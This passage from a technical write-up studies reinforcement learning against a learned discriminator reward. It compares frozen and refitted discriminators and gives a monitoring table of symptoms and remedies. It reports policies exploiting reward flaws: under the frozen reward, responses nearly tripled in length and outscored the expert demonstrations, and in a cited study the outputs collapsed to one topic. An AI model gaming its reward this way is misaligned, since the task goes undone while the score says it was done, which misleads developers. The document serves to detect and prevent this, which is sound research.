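Unlike the other generators, a policy under training changes in whatever direction raises its score. Wiliński and colleagues tested what happens if the discriminator is held fixed as the policy changes.

Each run trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 4,000 GPT-5.1 demonstrations, half for each audience. Runs started from either the Instruct model or a version fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. Frozen runs kept the first discriminator throughout. The other runs refitted it at every batch, giving half the weight to the original data and half to the policy's responses from the last 30 steps with their matching demonstrations. The comparison was repeated without the length feature. The figures are win rates against the original Instruct model, excluding ties.

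| Starting model | Features | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | With length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned | With length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Instruct | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The fine-tuned model won 79.0% before reinforcement learning, so the frozen reward with the length feature made it much worse. Average response length grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. With refitting, it grew only from 553 to 648. The AUC under the frozen reward fell to 0.076, which means the policy's responses outscored the expert's more than nine times in ten.

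This happened because the frozen discriminator gave positive weights to both length and its square for both audiences. As a response grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, these two terms alone raise the logit by about 2.4 for adults and 2.1 for children. No term that depends only on length lowers the score when a response is longer than the demonstrations. Such weights could fit the original data well if the demonstrations varied more in length than the negatives, because the longest responses would then mostly be the expert's. The error appears only when the policy writes long responses far more often than the expert does.

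Without the length feature, freezing the discriminator did almost no harm. The frozen reward improved the fine-tuned model from 79.0% to 83.7%, though the two figures come from separate rounds of judging. Choosing the features well therefore protected nearly as well as refitting.

Ye and colleagues saw a similar failure with a discriminator that read the full text. They fine-tuned a student on GPT-5-Chat's responses, trained a discriminator on the student's outputs for two epochs, and froze it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. A discriminator trained alongside the student remained stable for thousands of steps, but it did not prevent all lengthening. On the main test set, their seven-billion-parameter student averaged 414 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 320 for plain fine-tuning.

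Both experiments used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.01 for Wiliński and colleagues, 0.001 for Ye and colleagues), which limits what they show about frozen rewards. With log D as the reward and β = 0.01, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by D¹⁰⁰, so raising D from 0.5 to 0.6 makes that factor about 80 million times larger. At this setting, even an exact reward would push the policy far past the demonstrations. A discriminator that is updated as the policy changes corrects this by lowering the scores of responses the policy has started to produce too often. Neither experiment tested a frozen logit at β = 1, where, in theory, a matched reward leads to the demonstration distribution.

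Refitting doesn't fix a poor choice of features either. Damani and colleagues retrained their discriminator throughout, but when they gave it whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's responses swung between long and short. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training more stable and raised the reward for story quality.

### What the frozen runs say about base and SFT negatives

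PARED used GPT-OSS-20B's responses only for the best-of-16 test, not for the frozen discriminators in policy training. The training algorithm takes its first negatives from the reference policy, which is also the starting policy, and the frozen runs use the same first fit. So the negatives were almost certainly SFT responses in runs that started from the fine-tuned model and Instruct responses in runs that started from Instruct, although Wiliński and colleagues do not state this for each run.

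Every frozen reward therefore had negatives matched to its starting policy, and the experiment shows that this initial match isn't enough under a weak penalty. The experiment doesn't show which kind of negatives is better, because the starting policy changed along with them. Comparing them would take two more runs, using each discriminator to train the other's starting model. The Instruct model also differs from a purely pretrained base model, because its developers had already trained it to follow instructions.

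The length failure fits the earlier concern about what remains after good fine-tuning. Before policy training, the AUC was 0.83 against the Instruct model and 0.52 against the fine-tuned one. The eight features barely distinguished the demonstrations from the SFT negatives, yet the discriminator still put large weights on length, and strong optimisation acted on them. With the frozen reward, training from the Instruct model left response lengths within about 90 tokens of the demonstrations'. Each setup was run only once, so the difference could partly be luck.

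The results for refitted rewards conflict. On the GPT-5.1 demonstrations, starting from the fine-tuned model gave 85.8%, compared with 72.1% when starting from Instruct. On the DeepSeek-V3.2 demonstrations, starting from the fine-tuned model gave 66.6%, compared with 71.7% when starting from Instruct. Ye and colleagues found that skipping the initial fine-tuning lowered their student's score from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to a gap so wide that it made the discriminator's task too easy. That run also changed both the starting policy and its negatives at once.

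The wins also don't prove that the policies came closer to the expert. A measure of distance between the policy's features and the demonstrations' rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 when the refitted run started from the fine-tuned model, even though the win rate also rose. Part of the gain may come from the Gemma model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which add information about quality from outside the demonstrations. Training the fine-tuned Qwen model on the plain average of those scores gave a win rate of only 73.8%, so the learned weights helped there. But the same average gave a fine-tuned four-billion-parameter Gemma model 75.9%, well above PARED's 61.8%.

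### Monitoring a training run

The simplest check during training uses a fixed copy of the reward to compare the policy's current responses with held-out demonstrations. If the two distributions agree, the AUC is 0.5 for any reward. An AUC below 0.5 means the policy outscores the expert and has gone too far in the reward's direction. A developer with a frozen reward can stop training at that point. By this rule, PARED's frozen run from the fine-tuned model should have stopped almost immediately, since its AUC started near 0.52.

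For a refitted discriminator, an AUC near 0.5 means that it can't find a difference, perhaps only because its features leave the difference out. Keeping the first discriminator as a second measure takes little extra work. Both should be tracked alongside average response length, variety within each group and a periodic outside judgement of quality. Bou and colleagues show why variety matters. They trained a model to write paper abstracts under a frozen reward, which came from a prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 rather than a trained discriminator. The reward kept rising, yet 125 of the 128 final abstracts described microplastics in Pacific oysters.

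The following table lists the symptoms and their likely causes. Several of the remedies follow from the theory but have not yet been tested directly on text.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to the negatives or features |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of exp(r) and exp(−r) are both above 1 on held-out data | Overconfidence, often from memorised examples | Add negatives on new prompts; use fewer features; recalibrate |
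| One average is above 1 and the other below | Wrong value of ν, or different prompts in the two classes | Generate negatives for the same prompts as the demonstrations |
| Average of exp(r) over negatives is far below 1, or one sample dominates it | Negatives rarely resemble demonstrations | Stop truncating samples; use a generator closer to the expert |
| Discriminator is almost perfect within a few steps | Formatting or authorship cues, or a density chasm | Clean both classes alike; try SFT negatives; remove features that identify the author |
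| AUC is near 0.5 before policy training | Fine-tuning has left little to learn, or the features miss it | Add features for the missing behaviour; otherwise skip the reward |
| AUC is high but best-of-N barely helps | The reward separates sources and not one model's responses | Take negatives from the model to be ranked; choose features that vary among its responses |
| Scores follow length within a prompt | Length shortcut | Match the length limits of both classes; remove length or summarise the text |
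| Policy outscores held-out demonstrations | Overshoot, or errors in a frozen reward | Draw new negatives from the current policy and refit; raise β |
| Accuracy on fresh responses swings below chance | Discriminator follows only the latest policy | Mix in negatives from recent policies |
| Accuracy drops on some kinds of prompt | Demonstrations and negatives cover too few subjects | Collect both classes on the missing subjects |
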